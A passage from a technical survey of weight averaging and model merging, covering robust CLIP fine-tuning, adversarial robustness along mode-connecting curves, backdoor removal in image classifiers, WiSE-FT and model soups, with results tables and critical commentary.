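Wang and Wang prove a bound on the merged network's expected error that shrinks as each learner gets better at its own task. The proof assumes a convex loss, for which the average of two networks never has a higher loss than the average of their losses. This rules out the loss barriers that make merging difficult. *Generalist++* (2025) adds a bound on how much the merged network depends on individual training examples. That bound includes a term for how far the learners have moved from the previous merged network, which fits the practice of restarting them often.

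### Robust versions of CLIP

CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI, converts images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. It classifies an image by finding the caption with the most similar embedding, so it can handle classes it was never explicitly trained on. Standard CLIP has almost no robustness, and researchers have fine-tuned it adversarially in two main ways. TeCoA trains the model to match attacked images to the caption for the correct class. FARE doesn't use captions, and instead trains the model to keep the embedding of each attacked image close to the one the original CLIP gives the clean image. TeCoA does better on the classes used in fine-tuning, while FARE usually transfers better to new datasets.

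In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026) train a TeCoA learner and a FARE learner side by side from the same CLIP encoder and keep a moving average of their equal mixture. They report that such learners drift apart and that merging them becomes unstable. Wang and Wang's restarts prevent this by overwriting the learners' weights, but Nguyen and colleagues argue that overwriting limits how far each learner can specialise. They instead add a loss term that makes the learners respond similarly to clean images.

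The table shows their results for a large encoder trained on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. The attacked columns give accuracy under AutoAttack at that limit, and the last two columns are averages over 13 other datasets.

| | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Others, clean | Others, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, trained alone | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained alone | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |
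| TeCoA learner before merging | 77.3% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 28.4% |
| FARE learner before merging | 73.1% | 37.6% | 61.4% | 33.3% |
| Merged encoder | 78.1% | 47.1% | 62.2% | 34.5% |

The merged encoder beats both separately trained encoders on every measure. The fairer comparison is with the two learners that were merged to make it. It beats both on three of the four measures, but on attacked ImageNet images it is 2.3 points less robust than its TeCoA learner. Training it takes about twice the computation of training a single encoder, and the moving average may account for part of the improvement.

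With a smaller encoder, merging involved more of a trade-off on ImageNet. Clean accuracy rose from 57.8% with TeCoA alone to 61.1%, but accuracy under attack fell from 28.6% to 25.4%. On the other datasets, the merged encoder still had the highest accuracy of those Nguyen and colleagues tested, on both clean and attacked images.

Both of those learners are robust. Combining a robust network with a standard one may be harder because their weights differ more. *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) reports that standard and robust networks of the same architecture have clearly different weight distributions, and argues that one fixed network can hardly contain both kinds of weights.

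They may not need to share the same layers. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of standard CLIP with the corresponding parts of a FARE encoder, one after another, starting from the input. On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, replacing only the layer that reads in image patches raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the first attention module raised it to 80.7%, and replacing later layers added little.

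That first layer had learned to suppress fine detail, where much of an adversarial perturbation lies. Replacing deeper layers lowered both clean and robust accuracy on a flower dataset not used in the fine-tuning. These results suggest that a single λ for the whole network is a poor choice, and that the early layers should come mostly from the robust encoder and the later ones mostly from the standard one. Nie and colleagues swapped whole modules, so it is an open question whether averaging with a different λ in each layer works as well. The 80.7% is also worth checking for gradient masking. It is surprisingly high, given that Nguyen and colleagues measured 64.1% for a complete FARE encoder on Caltech101, a similar dataset, at the same attack limit.

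### Mixing outputs instead of weights

One can also leave both networks intact and mix their predictions. In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) combine the output probabilities of a standard and a robust classifier. The method relies on the robust classifier being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

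Suppose there are two classes, and the mixture gives the robust classifier a weight of 0.6 and the standard one 0.4. If the robust classifier favours the correct class by 0.8 on an attacked image, it contributes a lead of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The standard classifier can reduce that lead by at most 0.4, even if it is completely fooled, so the prediction stays correct. On a clean image, the robust classifier might favour the wrong class by 0.2 while the standard one favours the correct class by 0.9. The mixture then favours the correct class by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.24.

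Even a fixed share therefore keeps many of the robust classifier's confident answers and corrects many of its low-confidence mistakes. Bai and colleagues also train a small network to adjust the share for each image, based on whether it looks attacked. With this network, the system reached 85.21% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 38.72% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. When they submitted it to RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, it ranked second in robustness, and its clean accuracy was about ten percentage points higher than that of any other listed model.

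That is a much larger improvement than RiFT's two points on the same dataset, although the underlying networks differ. However, both classifiers have to run on every image, which doubles the computation if they are equally large. A network with mixed weights runs only once per image.

Rebuffi and colleagues compared mixing predictions with mixing weights, using the same pair of tokens. Mixing predictions gave better combinations of clean and robust accuracy, but mixing weights came close with half the computation. Mixing predictions also works for networks trained separately, whereas averaging the weights of a separately trained robust network and standard network destroys both kinds of accuracy over most of the path between them.

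## Loss of robustness on paths between trained networks

A straight line between two independently trained networks usually crosses a region of high loss, but a curve can often go around it. The networks along such a curve classify clean images nearly as well as the endpoints. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, attacked these networks and found that they can be less robust than the endpoints, even when both endpoints are robust. Training the curve on attacked images can prevent this.

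### How a curve avoids the barrier

Zhao and colleagues used a method that Garipov and colleagues introduced in 2018. Its usual form is a quadratic Bézier curve from network A to network B:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²A + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²B

Here t runs from 0 at A to 1 at B. The control point θ is a third complete list of weights, and the curve bends towards it. Each training step picks a random t, measures the loss of the network φ(t) on a batch of images, and changes θ to lower that loss while keeping A and B fixed.

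In the two-weight example from the first section, averaging (1, 4) and (4, 1) gave 6.25x instead of 4x. With a control point of (1.5, 1.5), the curve's midpoint has weights (2, 2) and outputs exactly 4x. A quarter of the way along, the curve gives 3.95x, while the straight line gives 5.69x.

The midpoint of the curve is A/4 + θ/2 + B/4, so half of the mixture comes from θ, the newly trained weights. Finding a curve therefore takes training data and computation, unlike plain averaging. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) report that existing methods don't reliably connect independently trained networks, and that researchers have tested them mainly on basic convolutional networks, VGG and ResNet.

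### Robust loss on ordinary curves

Zhao and colleagues trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and used curves to connect three kinds of pairs: two ordinary networks, an ordinary and an adversarially trained network, and two adversarially trained networks. They trained each curve for 100 epochs on clean images, then attacked nine evenly spaced networks along it using ten-step PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

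The clean loss showed no barrier for any of the three pairs. The loss under attack rose between the endpoints for all three, most clearly when at least one endpoint was robust. Zhao and colleagues show the size of the rise only in plots.

The pair of robust networks is the most informative, because the loss under attack could have stayed low along the whole path between them. Instead, the networks in between were less robust than either endpoint. When only one endpoint is robust, the loss under attack has to rise somewhere along the path.

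A path can therefore have good clean accuracy throughout and still lose robustness. This is probably because the control point was trained only on clean images, and ordinary training doesn't produce robustness. The result doesn't show that a plain average of two robust networks would be just as vulnerable, since that average contains no weights trained only on clean images.

Wang, Li and Liu (2023), in *Robust Mode Connectivity-Oriented Adversarial Defense*, found that accuracy under attack also falls between trained networks. They used an ordinary curve to connect a 110-layer ResNet trained against ℓ∞ attacks to one trained against ℓ2 attacks, and robust accuracy along the curve was low under both attacks. A higher loss alone would not show this, because the networks could be making the same number of mistakes with more confidence.

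### Curvature in input space

Zhao and colleagues also found that the loss under attack closely followed the curvature of the loss in input space. They measured this by the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. It gives the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½δᵀHδ

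where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and H is the input Hessian. Their explanation for the link rests on three assumptions:

- The clean loss for each image is the same all along the curve.
- The expansion is accurate for perturbations within the attack limit.
- The gradient points almost exactly in the most sharply curved direction.

They use the first assumption to derive that the length of the gradient is also constant along the curve, so each of the first two terms contributes the same amount at every point. Under the third assumption, the worst perturbation of length ε adds ½ε²λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue. Any change in robust loss along the curve must therefore come from changes in λ.

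However, the first assumption is too strong to explain the barrier. Equal losses imply equal gradients only if the losses also agree for all slightly altered versions of the image. In that case, the curvature and the robust loss would also be constant along the curve, so there would be no barrier.

In practice, the slope probably changes along with the curvature, and either can raise the robust loss. With ε = 0.5, a slope of 1 and a curvature of 2, the attack adds 0.75 to the loss. Raising the curvature to 10 increases this to 1.75, and so does raising the slope to 3. The correlation is therefore a useful description, but it doesn't show that curvature is the cause. Zhao and colleagues add that the eigenvalue tracked the robust loss much better than it tracked the error rate under attack.

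### Curves trained on attacked images

Zhao and colleagues then trained curves adversarially, running PGD against the network φ(t) at each step and updating θ on the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, this removed the barrier between two robust networks, but a barrier remained between an ordinary network and a robust one.

Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, used adversarially trained curves to connect robust networks trained on CIFAR-100. Without alignment, the curves still had barriers in both clean and robust accuracy. Aligning the endpoints first, by matching units with similar activations, removed or greatly reduced the clean barrier and significantly reduced the robust one. At the midpoint of an aligned curve between two 32-layer ResNets, clean accuracy was 5.3 points higher than at the endpoints, and robust accuracy under PGD was 1.3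 points higher.

Tatro and colleagues conclude that the barrier Zhao and colleagues reported is mostly an artefact of the arbitrary order of units. This conclusion seems too strong, because Zhao and colleagues removed the barrier without alignment, by training the curve on attacked images. Network size may explain the difference between the two studies. Tatro and colleagues found that alignment helped small networks most on clean images, and their 32-layer ResNet has 0.47 million weights, far fewer than a VGG network.

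The gain at the midpoint is also hard to interpret. Fitting the curve adds a long period of adversarial training, and averaging weights within a single adversarial run already gives a gain of this size. A fair control would train one endpoint for the same extra time and average its weights, to test whether connecting it to a second network adds anything.

### Choosing the best network on a curve

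Wang, Li and Liu use adversarially trained curves to defend against several kinds of attack at once. They train endpoints against different norms and fit a curve between them. At each step of the training attack, they try a perturbation in every norm and keep the one that raises the loss most. They then choose the point on the curve with the highest worst-case robust accuracy across the norms.

They call the approach population-based because a curve supplies many candidate networks. In a longer version, they pick good points from two curves, train them further against different attacks and connect the resulting networks with a new curve. The table gives their results for the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 under PGD, with perturbation limits of 8/255 in ℓ∞, 1 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. Joint training uses the same mixed attack on a single network.

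| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 85.00% | 49.03% | 29.66% | 16.61% |
| Joint, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 81.61% | 48.57% | 45.92% | 35.64% |
| One curve, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 80.90% | 48.19% | 48.63% | 38.05% |
| Joint, three norms | 81.35% | 40.14% | 48.58% | 47.50% |
| Repeated curves, three norms | 81.76% | 46.21% | 51.86% | 46.23% |

With two norms, the curve gains 2.7 points under ℓ2 attacks and loses slightly on clean images and under ℓ∞ attacks. Training it takes 350 passes through the data, counting both endpoints, compared with 200 for joint training. With three norms, the repeated curves gain six points under ℓ∞ attacks and lose only about one under ℓ1, but training them takes around 400 passes.

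A version that needs less training gives better evidence for the method. In *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks*, Wang, Li and Hero (2024) trained one network against ℓ∞ attacks, fine-tuned a copy against ℓ1 attacks for ten passes, and fitted a curve between the two. The whole procedure takes about 210 passes. The best single network on the curve had 82.66% clean accuracy and, under AutoAttack, 44.88% in ℓ∞, 45.88% in ℓ2 and 43.97% in ℓ1. Joint training in three norms gave 81.35% clean accuracy and 37.87%, 45.9% and 45.27% under the same attacks. Compared with joint training, the best network on the curve was seven points more accurate against ℓ∞ attacks and 1.3 points less accurate against ℓ1 attacks, with slightly better clean accuracy.

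The experiment does not compare the curve with the straight line between the same two endpoints. Both endpoints were trained from the same earlier network, and Croce and colleagues found that straight-line mixtures of such networks can stay robust without further training. Attacking the straight-line mixtures of these two endpoints would show how much the curve contributes to robustness.

### Straight lines between robust networks

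No paper appears to have measured robust accuracy on straight lines between independently trained robust networks, including papers from 2025 and 2026. A plain average of two such networks' weights would probably fail even on clean images.

Aligning the networks might preserve robustness along the straight line between them. Tatro and colleagues prove that alignment lowers an upper bound on the loss along this line, but lowering the bound doesn't guarantee a lower loss. Testing whether robustness survives would take little compute. One would align two adversarially trained networks, interpolate between their weights, restore the lost variance with REPAIR, and run AutoAttack at several points on the line.

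Recent work has instead measured how sharply the loss rises when the weights change. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) found that this sharpness increases between the endpoints of both curved and straight low-loss paths. In *SAM-on-the-Curve*, Calatrava, Zhang and Wang (2026) trained curves to stay in flatter regions by accounting for the small weight change that most increases the loss. For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, midpoint accuracy on clean images was 92.33%, compared with 92.07% on an ordinary curve. Under the strongest defocus blur, midpoint accuracy was 52.44%, compared with 46.35%.

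That is a clear gain on unseen images. But Calatrava and colleagues tested only one pair of endpoints per architecture and didn't apply the same flatness training to the endpoints, so the gain may come from that training rather than the path. They also warn that flatness in the weights doesn't necessarily imply robustness to altered inputs, and they leave testing against PGD and FGSM attacks to future work.

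### Removing a planted backdoor

Losing a learned behaviour along a path is useful against some kinds of tampering. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a trigger, such as a small white block, to some training images and changes their labels to a target class. The trained network then predicts the target class for any image with the trigger but otherwise behaves normally.

Zhao and colleagues planted the same backdoor in two networks by altering 10% of the training images. They fitted a curve between the networks using only a small set of clean images. Most networks on the curve lost the backdoor, and those near the ends also kept most of their clean accuracy. For VGG on CIFAR-10, the table gives clean accuracy followed by the backdoor's success rate for each number of clean images.

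| Method | 2,500 images | 250 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve at t = 0.1 | 88%; 1.1% | 77%; 3.3% | 63%; 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 84%; 1.5% | 74%; 1.9% | 46%; 2.8% |
| Training from scratch | 50%; 0.4% | 30%; 3.2% | 20%; 2.1% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 88%; 43% | 82%; 79% | 81%; 82% |
| Random noise on the weights | 21%; 97% | 21%; 97% | 21%; 97% |

Fine-tuning removes this backdoor about as well as the curve does, so the curve's advantage here is higher clean accuracy. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, both methods gave a ResNet 89% clean accuracy using 250 clean images, but the backdoor still worked 63% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 4.3% on the curve.

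At t = 0.1, the weights are 0.81A + 0.18θ + 0.01B. The second network, B, contributes only 1% directly, while the control point θ, which was trained on clean images, contributes 18%. The repair therefore looks more like limited fine-tuning than merging, and it is not evidence that plain averaging removes backdoors.

The noise control also has two weaknesses. For each weight, Zhao and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise to the full difference between the two endpoints, but if the curve's control point lies roughly midway between them, the network at t = 0.1 has moved only about a tenth as far. A network with 21% clean accuracy may also predict the target class for most images, with or without the trigger, which would count as a working backdoor. The control shows that large random changes don't repair a network, but noise matched to the distance moved along the curve would be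 a fairer test.

Someone repairing a network can't measure how often an unknown backdoor works, so Zhao and colleagues suggest moving along the curve until clean accuracy has dropped by about six percentage points. They also tested an attacker who anticipates the repair and plants the backdoor along a whole curve before releasing its endpoints. A new curve trained on 2,500 clean images still gave 90% clean accuracy and cut the backdoor's success rate to 3.8%, compared with 88% and 4.1% for fine-tuning.

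The repair has worked poorly against other backdoors. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the version that starts with a single tampered network and connects it to a fine-tuned copy of itself. They used eight kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10, each at two doses, and 2,500 clean images for the repair. Clean accuracy stayed above 92%, but the backdoor's success rate fell below 15% in only one of the 16 cases, which used BadNet, the type of attack Zhao and colleagues had studied. A backdoor that blends a faint pattern into the image still worked 99% of the time at the higher dose.

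Peng and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned copy stays in the same low-loss region as the original for both clean and triggered images, so networks along the curve between them keep the backdoor. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reached a similar conclusion using straight paths, finding that many repaired networks remain close to the backdoored one.

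Their remedy reorders the copy's units to match the original's as badly as possible, which leaves the copy's function unchanged but moves its weights far from the original's. They then train a curve between the two networks on clean images. Networks along this curve have a high loss on triggered images and a somewhat raised loss on clean ones. To recover clean accuracy, they take a network from the curve, align it with the original and fit a second curve between them. After three rounds, the backdoor's success rate was below 13% in all 16 cases, and clean accuracy was on average 2.8 points lower than before the repair.

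## Mixing pre-trained and fine-tuned weights under natural shifts

Most of the mixtures described so far improved one kind of accuracy but reduced another. Broadly trained models such as CLIP are the clearest exception. Averaging CLIP's original weights with those of a fine-tuned copy often makes it more accurate on natural shifts, with little or no loss on the data used for fine-tuning. This benefit doesn't seem to extend to adversarial attacks.

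### What fine-tuning can damage

Because CLIP matches images with captions, it can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet, which researchers call zero-shot classification. Fine-tuning on ImageNet's labelled photographs makes it more accurate on similar photographs. But any feature that helps classify the training photographs lowers the training loss, including coincidences such as the usual background of a class, and nothing in the loss preserves abilities that those photographs don't require.

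Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, measured how fine-tuning affects accuracy on five variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-R is the set of renditions that Croce and colleagues also used. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, and ImageNet Sketch contains sketches. ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that an ordinary ResNet50 misclassified. Fine-tuning a large CLIP model raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2%, but its average accuracy on the five variants fell from 73.3% to 68.6%. Accuracy improved only on ImageNet-V2, the variant most like ImageNet.

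Accuracy on the target data doesn't reveal this damage. With a smaller CLIP model, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart but accuracies on the shifted data up to 8 points apart. Longer training can also do harm. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that as fine-tuning continued, models fitted the target data ever more closely but gradually lost accuracy on shifted data.

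### WiSE-FT

As a remedy, Wortsman and colleagues proposed WiSE-FT, which fine-tunes the model as usual and then interpolates between the original weights A and the fine-tuned weights B. The table shows accuracy for the large CLIP model, where λ is the share of B in the mix.

| λ | ImageNet | Mean of the five variants | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 76.6% | 73.3% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 60.9% | 68.5% | 77.6% |
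| 0.2 | 83.2% | 76.7% | 76.5% | 90.3% | 64.3% | 71.6% | 80.8% |
| 0.4 | 86.2% | 77.3% | 79.2% | 89.9% | 65.0% | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 64.7% | 71.1% | 79.9% |
| 0.8 | 86.9% | 73.3% | 78.4% | 85.1% | 61.7% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2% | 68.6% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 63.3% | 65.4% |

Every mixture from λ = 0.4 to λ = 0.8 did at least as well as the better endpoint, both on ImageNet and on the average of the variants. The equal mixture gets 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the variants, well above the 81.4% and about 71% expected from tossing a coin to choose which endpoint classifies each image.

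More accurate networks usually do better on shifted data too, so Wortsman and colleagues also compare networks by effective robustness:

accuracy on shifted data − accuracy predicted from the target data

The prediction comes from a curve fitted to many networks trained only on the target data. If such networks typically get 65% on a variant when they get 86% on ImageNet, a network that gets 86% on ImageNet and 77% on the variant has an effective robustness of 12 points. WiSE-FT raises both effective robustness and accuracy.

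Trying another λ requires no further training, but choosing the best λ for a shift requires labelled examples from it. Wortsman and colleagues recommend λ = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. For the two CLIP models they examined most closely, no single value of λ beat 0.5 by more than 0.4 percentage points on the average of target and shifted accuracy.

An equal mixture lowers accuracy on the target data for some other models. ALIGN and BASIC, like CLIP, were trained on images and captions, while the ViT-H model was trained on a large set of labelled images. Each cell gives accuracy on ImageNet, then mean accuracy over the five variants.

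| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller (ViT-B/16) | 68.3%; 58.1% | 81.3%; 53.8% | 81.7%; 63.0% |
| ALIGN | 76.4%; 74.6% | 88.2%; 75.0% | 86.3%; 78.4% |
| ViT-H | 72.9%; 65.3% | 85.4%; 69.8% | 82.9%; 72.1% |
| BASIC-M | 81.4%; 74.5% | 86.2%; 73.2% | 85.6%; 77.3% |
| BASIC-L | 85.6%; 84.1% | 87.5%; 76.3% | 87.9%; 83.4% |

ALIGN lost 1.9 points on ImageNet and ViT-H lost 2.5. Using a larger share of the fine-tuned weights avoids most of this loss. At λ = 0.8, ViT-H stayed within 0.2 points of the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and was still 2.2 points better on the variants. The original BASIC-L was already so accurate that the equal mixture did slightly worse on the variants.

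Mixing can improve robustness even when the original model is poor at the task. On satellite images, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 23.8% in the worst region, yet averaging its weights equally with those of a fine-tuned copy raised the copy's accuracy there from 46.0% to 49.5%, while lowering accuracy on the target data by 0.3 points.

### Model soups

People who fine-tune a model usually try many settings, keep the most accurate network and discard the rest. In *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), the researchers averaged those networks instead. A uniform soup is a plain average of all of them. A greedy soup adds them one at a time:

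1. Rank the networks by accuracy on images held out from training.
2. Start with the best one.
3. Average in the next network, and keep it only if accuracy on the held-out images doesn't fall.
4. Continue to the end of the list.

A greedy soup therefore can't do worse than the best single network on the held-out images, though it could on other data. The next table gives results for 72 copies of a small CLIP model, each fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. The greedy soup used five of them.

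| | ImageNet | Mean of the five variants |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Second-best network | 79.89% | 43.87% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Soup with learned shares for each layer | 81.37% | 50.87% |
| Averaged predictions, all 72 | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Averaged predictions, chosen greedily | 81.90% | 49.44% |

The greedy soup gained 0.65 points on ImageNet and 2.9 on the variants. The uniform soup was best on the variants but slightly worse than the best single network on ImageNet.

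The gains are smaller when the networks are already very accurate. For ViT-G, a much larger image transformer, the greedy soup used 14 of 58 networks. It reached 90.94% on ImageNet, compared with 90.72% for the network that did best on the held-out images. On the variants, the soup reached 85.02%, compared with 84.38% for that network. Gains on ImageNet were also smaller when the networks were pre-trained on a smaller, less varied set of images.

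Greedy selection matters because a few poor networks can ruin a plain average. A high learning rate moves the weights far from the starting point, and a loss barrier can then separate even networks that started from the same weights. Wortsman and colleagues saw this most clearly when they fine-tuned language models at learning rates that differed by up to a factor of 1,000. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the best single fine-tuned T5-large scored 82.7%, the uniform soup 50.2% and the greedy soup 84.8%. On a grammar test scored as a correlation, where 0 means guessing, the uniform soup scored 0 and the greedy soup 62.7.

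Soups can also be combined with WiSE-FT. Both kinds of soup gave better combinations of accuracy on the target and shifted datasets than any of the single fine-tuned networks mixed with the pre-trained weights. Mixing the soups with the pre-trained weights further raised accuracy on the shifted datasets.

### Different features and different mistakes

In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) explain WiSE-FT by the variety of features the two endpoints use. They found that the mixture correctly classified a substantial number of shifted images that both endpoints got wrong.

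One example is an image of a brown dog standing on grass. In the training images, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. One network relies on shape and background, and scores the image 0.4 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 0 for camel. Another relies on shape and fur, and scores it 0.4 for dog, 0 for cow and 0.6 for camel. Both networks misclassify the image, but averaging their scores gives the correct answer, with 0.4 for dog and 0.3 each for cow and camel.

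The benefit can be large in a simple model of this kind. Suppose that, in shifted data, background and fur each lose their link to the true class with probability p and then indicate one of the three classes at random. A network that relies on only one of these features errs when that feature indicates a wrong class, which happens with probability 2p/3. The average errs only if both features indicate the same wrong class, which happens with probability 2p²/9 if they vary independently. With p = 0.6, the error rate is 40% for the single-feature network and 8% for the average.

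Heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction support this account, since the two endpoints relied on different regions and the mixture relied on a wider range. The corrected images are weaker evidence, because any change to a network will correct some of its errors by chance. Kiss and colleagues found that an unrelated network classified almost as many of these images correctly as the partner did. One could control for this by counting how many of them a third fine-tuned network classifies correctly.

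The account also predicts a problem if one network's scores are much larger than the other's. If the second network's scores in the example triple, the average becomes 0.8 for dog and 0.9 for camel, and the error returns. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuned models were highly overconfident on shifted data. They fine-tuned with two standard methods that reduce overconfidence, then mixed the result with the original weights. This raised average accuracy on the five variants by about 1.9 points over plain WiSE-FT.

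In the WiSE-FT experiments, by contrast, the pre-trained model had larger gaps between its top two scores on shifted data than the fine-tuned one. The two findings are compatible because the WiSE-FT measurement covered models with only the last layer fine-tuned, and a model with smaller gaps can still be too confident for its accuracy.

### Reduced variance

Averaging weights also reduces the effect of random choices in training, such as the order of the images. In the formula by Ramé and colleagues, this appears as lower variance, provided that the networks make different errors and their weights stay close together.

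The soup results fit this account in one respect. Wortsman and colleagues took pairs of networks fine-tuned from the same starting weights and measured the angle between the directions in which their weights had moved. Averaging helped more when the angle was closer to 90 degrees, as one would expect if the networks had picked up unrelated accidental changes.

But averaging predictions should reduce variance at least as well as averaging weights. Averaging predictions did do better on ImageNet, while soups did better on the variants, so something besides reduced variance must help soups there. The formula also assumes that all the networks come from the same kind of training, which is reasonable for a soup but not for WiSE-FT, where one endpoint has never been trained on the target data.

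### Staying near the original weights

A third explanation is that mixing limits how far fine-tuning moves the model from its original weights. If A is the original weights and B the fine-tuned weights, the mixture is A + λ(B − A), so its distance from the original is λ times that of the fine-tuned network. Averaging several fine-tuned networks into a soup also reduces this distance. If five networks are equally far from the original, in directions at right angles to one another, their average is 1/√5, or about 45%, as far away.

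Distance alone can't explain the gains, because other ways of staying close work less well. Wortsman and colleagues tried lower learning rates, fewer training steps and a penalty on the squared distance from the original weights. None matched the best combinations of target and shifted accuracy that WiSE-FT reached. The only alternative that did was an exponential moving average, which is closely related. If the average starts from the original weights and has decay rate τ, then after T steps it equals

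τᵀA + (1 − τᵀ)M

where M is the moving average of the fine-tuned weights alone. This is WiSE-FT applied to M.

Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, treat distance as more important. They fine-tuned a small CLIP model on ImageNet in several ways and found a correlation of −0.82 between the distance moved and accuracy on eight other datasets. However, their figures suggest that the correlation mostly reflects adversarial training.

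| Method | Relative distance from original | Trained on attacked images | Mean accuracy on eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | No | 59.3% |
| WiSE-FT | 0.08 | No | 60.4% |
| PMG-AFT | 0.13 | Yes | 45.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.38 | No | 57.2% |
| FARE | 0.43 | Yes | 44.7% |
| TeCoA | 0.47 | Yes | 38.8% |

PMG-AFT stayed close to the original weights and lost 14 points. Ordinary fine-tuning moved three times as far and lost only two.

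The distances also help explain why WiSE-FT scored only 70.2% on ImageNet in the same experiment, 4.7 points below ordinary fine-tuning's 74.9%. If both used the same fine-tuned weights, λ was about 0.08/0.38 ≈ 0.2. In the original WiSE-FT experiments, the smaller CLIP model lost a similar 4.9 points at λ = 0.2 but none at λ = 0.5.

### Flatness and sharpness

Many researchers expect a mismatch between training and test data to matter less in flat regions of the loss, so they expect these regions to help with natural shifts as well as in adversarial training.

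The soup experiments complicate this idea. Let C be the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between two networks, and let V measure how much the networks' score differences vary across classes, weighted by the soup's probabilities. Wortsman and colleagues derive the approximation

soup's loss − loss of averaged predictions ≈ ½λ(1 − λ)(V − C)

If the scores changed linearly with λ, C would equal V and the two methods would have the same loss. The soup has the lower loss when the loss curves upward strongly enough that C exceeds V. If the loss is constant along the path, C is zero, and since V is never negative, the soup can't have the lower loss. The formula predicted the measured differences in loss well, except at the highest learning rate.

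Direct measurements provide little support for flatness as an explanation. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) examined 71 of the fine-tuned CLIP models from the soup experiments, along with image transformers trained in other ways. Among transformers pre-trained on different amounts of data, models that performed much better were sometimes as sharp as the others or sharper.

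Abdollahpoorrostam (2024), in *In Search of the Successful Interpolation*, asked whether sharpness predicts when WiSE-FT will work. He compared nine CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. For some, a mixture with the original weights was clearly more accurate on ImageNet-A than the original. For others, no mixture was. He defined sharpness as

average of L(w + δ) − L(w)

where L is the loss on the shifted images and δ is random noise, proportional to the size of each weight. Scaling the noise this way corrects for the rescaling of layers that makes simpler measures of flatness unreliable.

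Overall sharpness didn't predict whether interpolation would succeed, and flatter models did worse on ImageNet-A. Abdollahpoorrostam then added noise to one layer at a time. In the models where interpolation failed, at least one layer had a sharpness near zero from the start of the path. In the models where it succeeded, such a layer appeared where accuracy peaked and began to fall. Setting a random half of the weights in these layers to zero before interpolating prevented the collapse in two failing models.

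This result is promising, but the layer-by-layer comparison covers only four models and one shifted dataset. The measure also needs labelled images from the shifted distribution, and anyone who has those can test each mixture's accuracy directly. It would be more useful if sharpness on the target data predicted the same problem.

Chopra and colleagues' measurements are consistent with the other studies. The largest curvature of the loss was only about 6% lower for WiSE-FT than for ordinary fine-tuning. TeCoA roughly halved this curvature, but its accuracy averaged 37% on three ImageNet variants, compared with 56% for WiSE-FT.

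The evidence on WiSE-FT supports variety of features more directly than the other three explanations, and reduced variance probably also contributes in model soups. Staying close to the pre-trained weights matters mainly because weights that are far apart don't average well.

### Failures and newer methods

WiSE-FT works less well when fine-tuning differs from the usual method. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) fine-tuned CLIP on partly masked images and found that mixing the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights about equally (a coefficient near 0.5) was no longer close to the best choice. It suggests this happened because fine-tuning had moved the weights out of the low-loss region around the original model.

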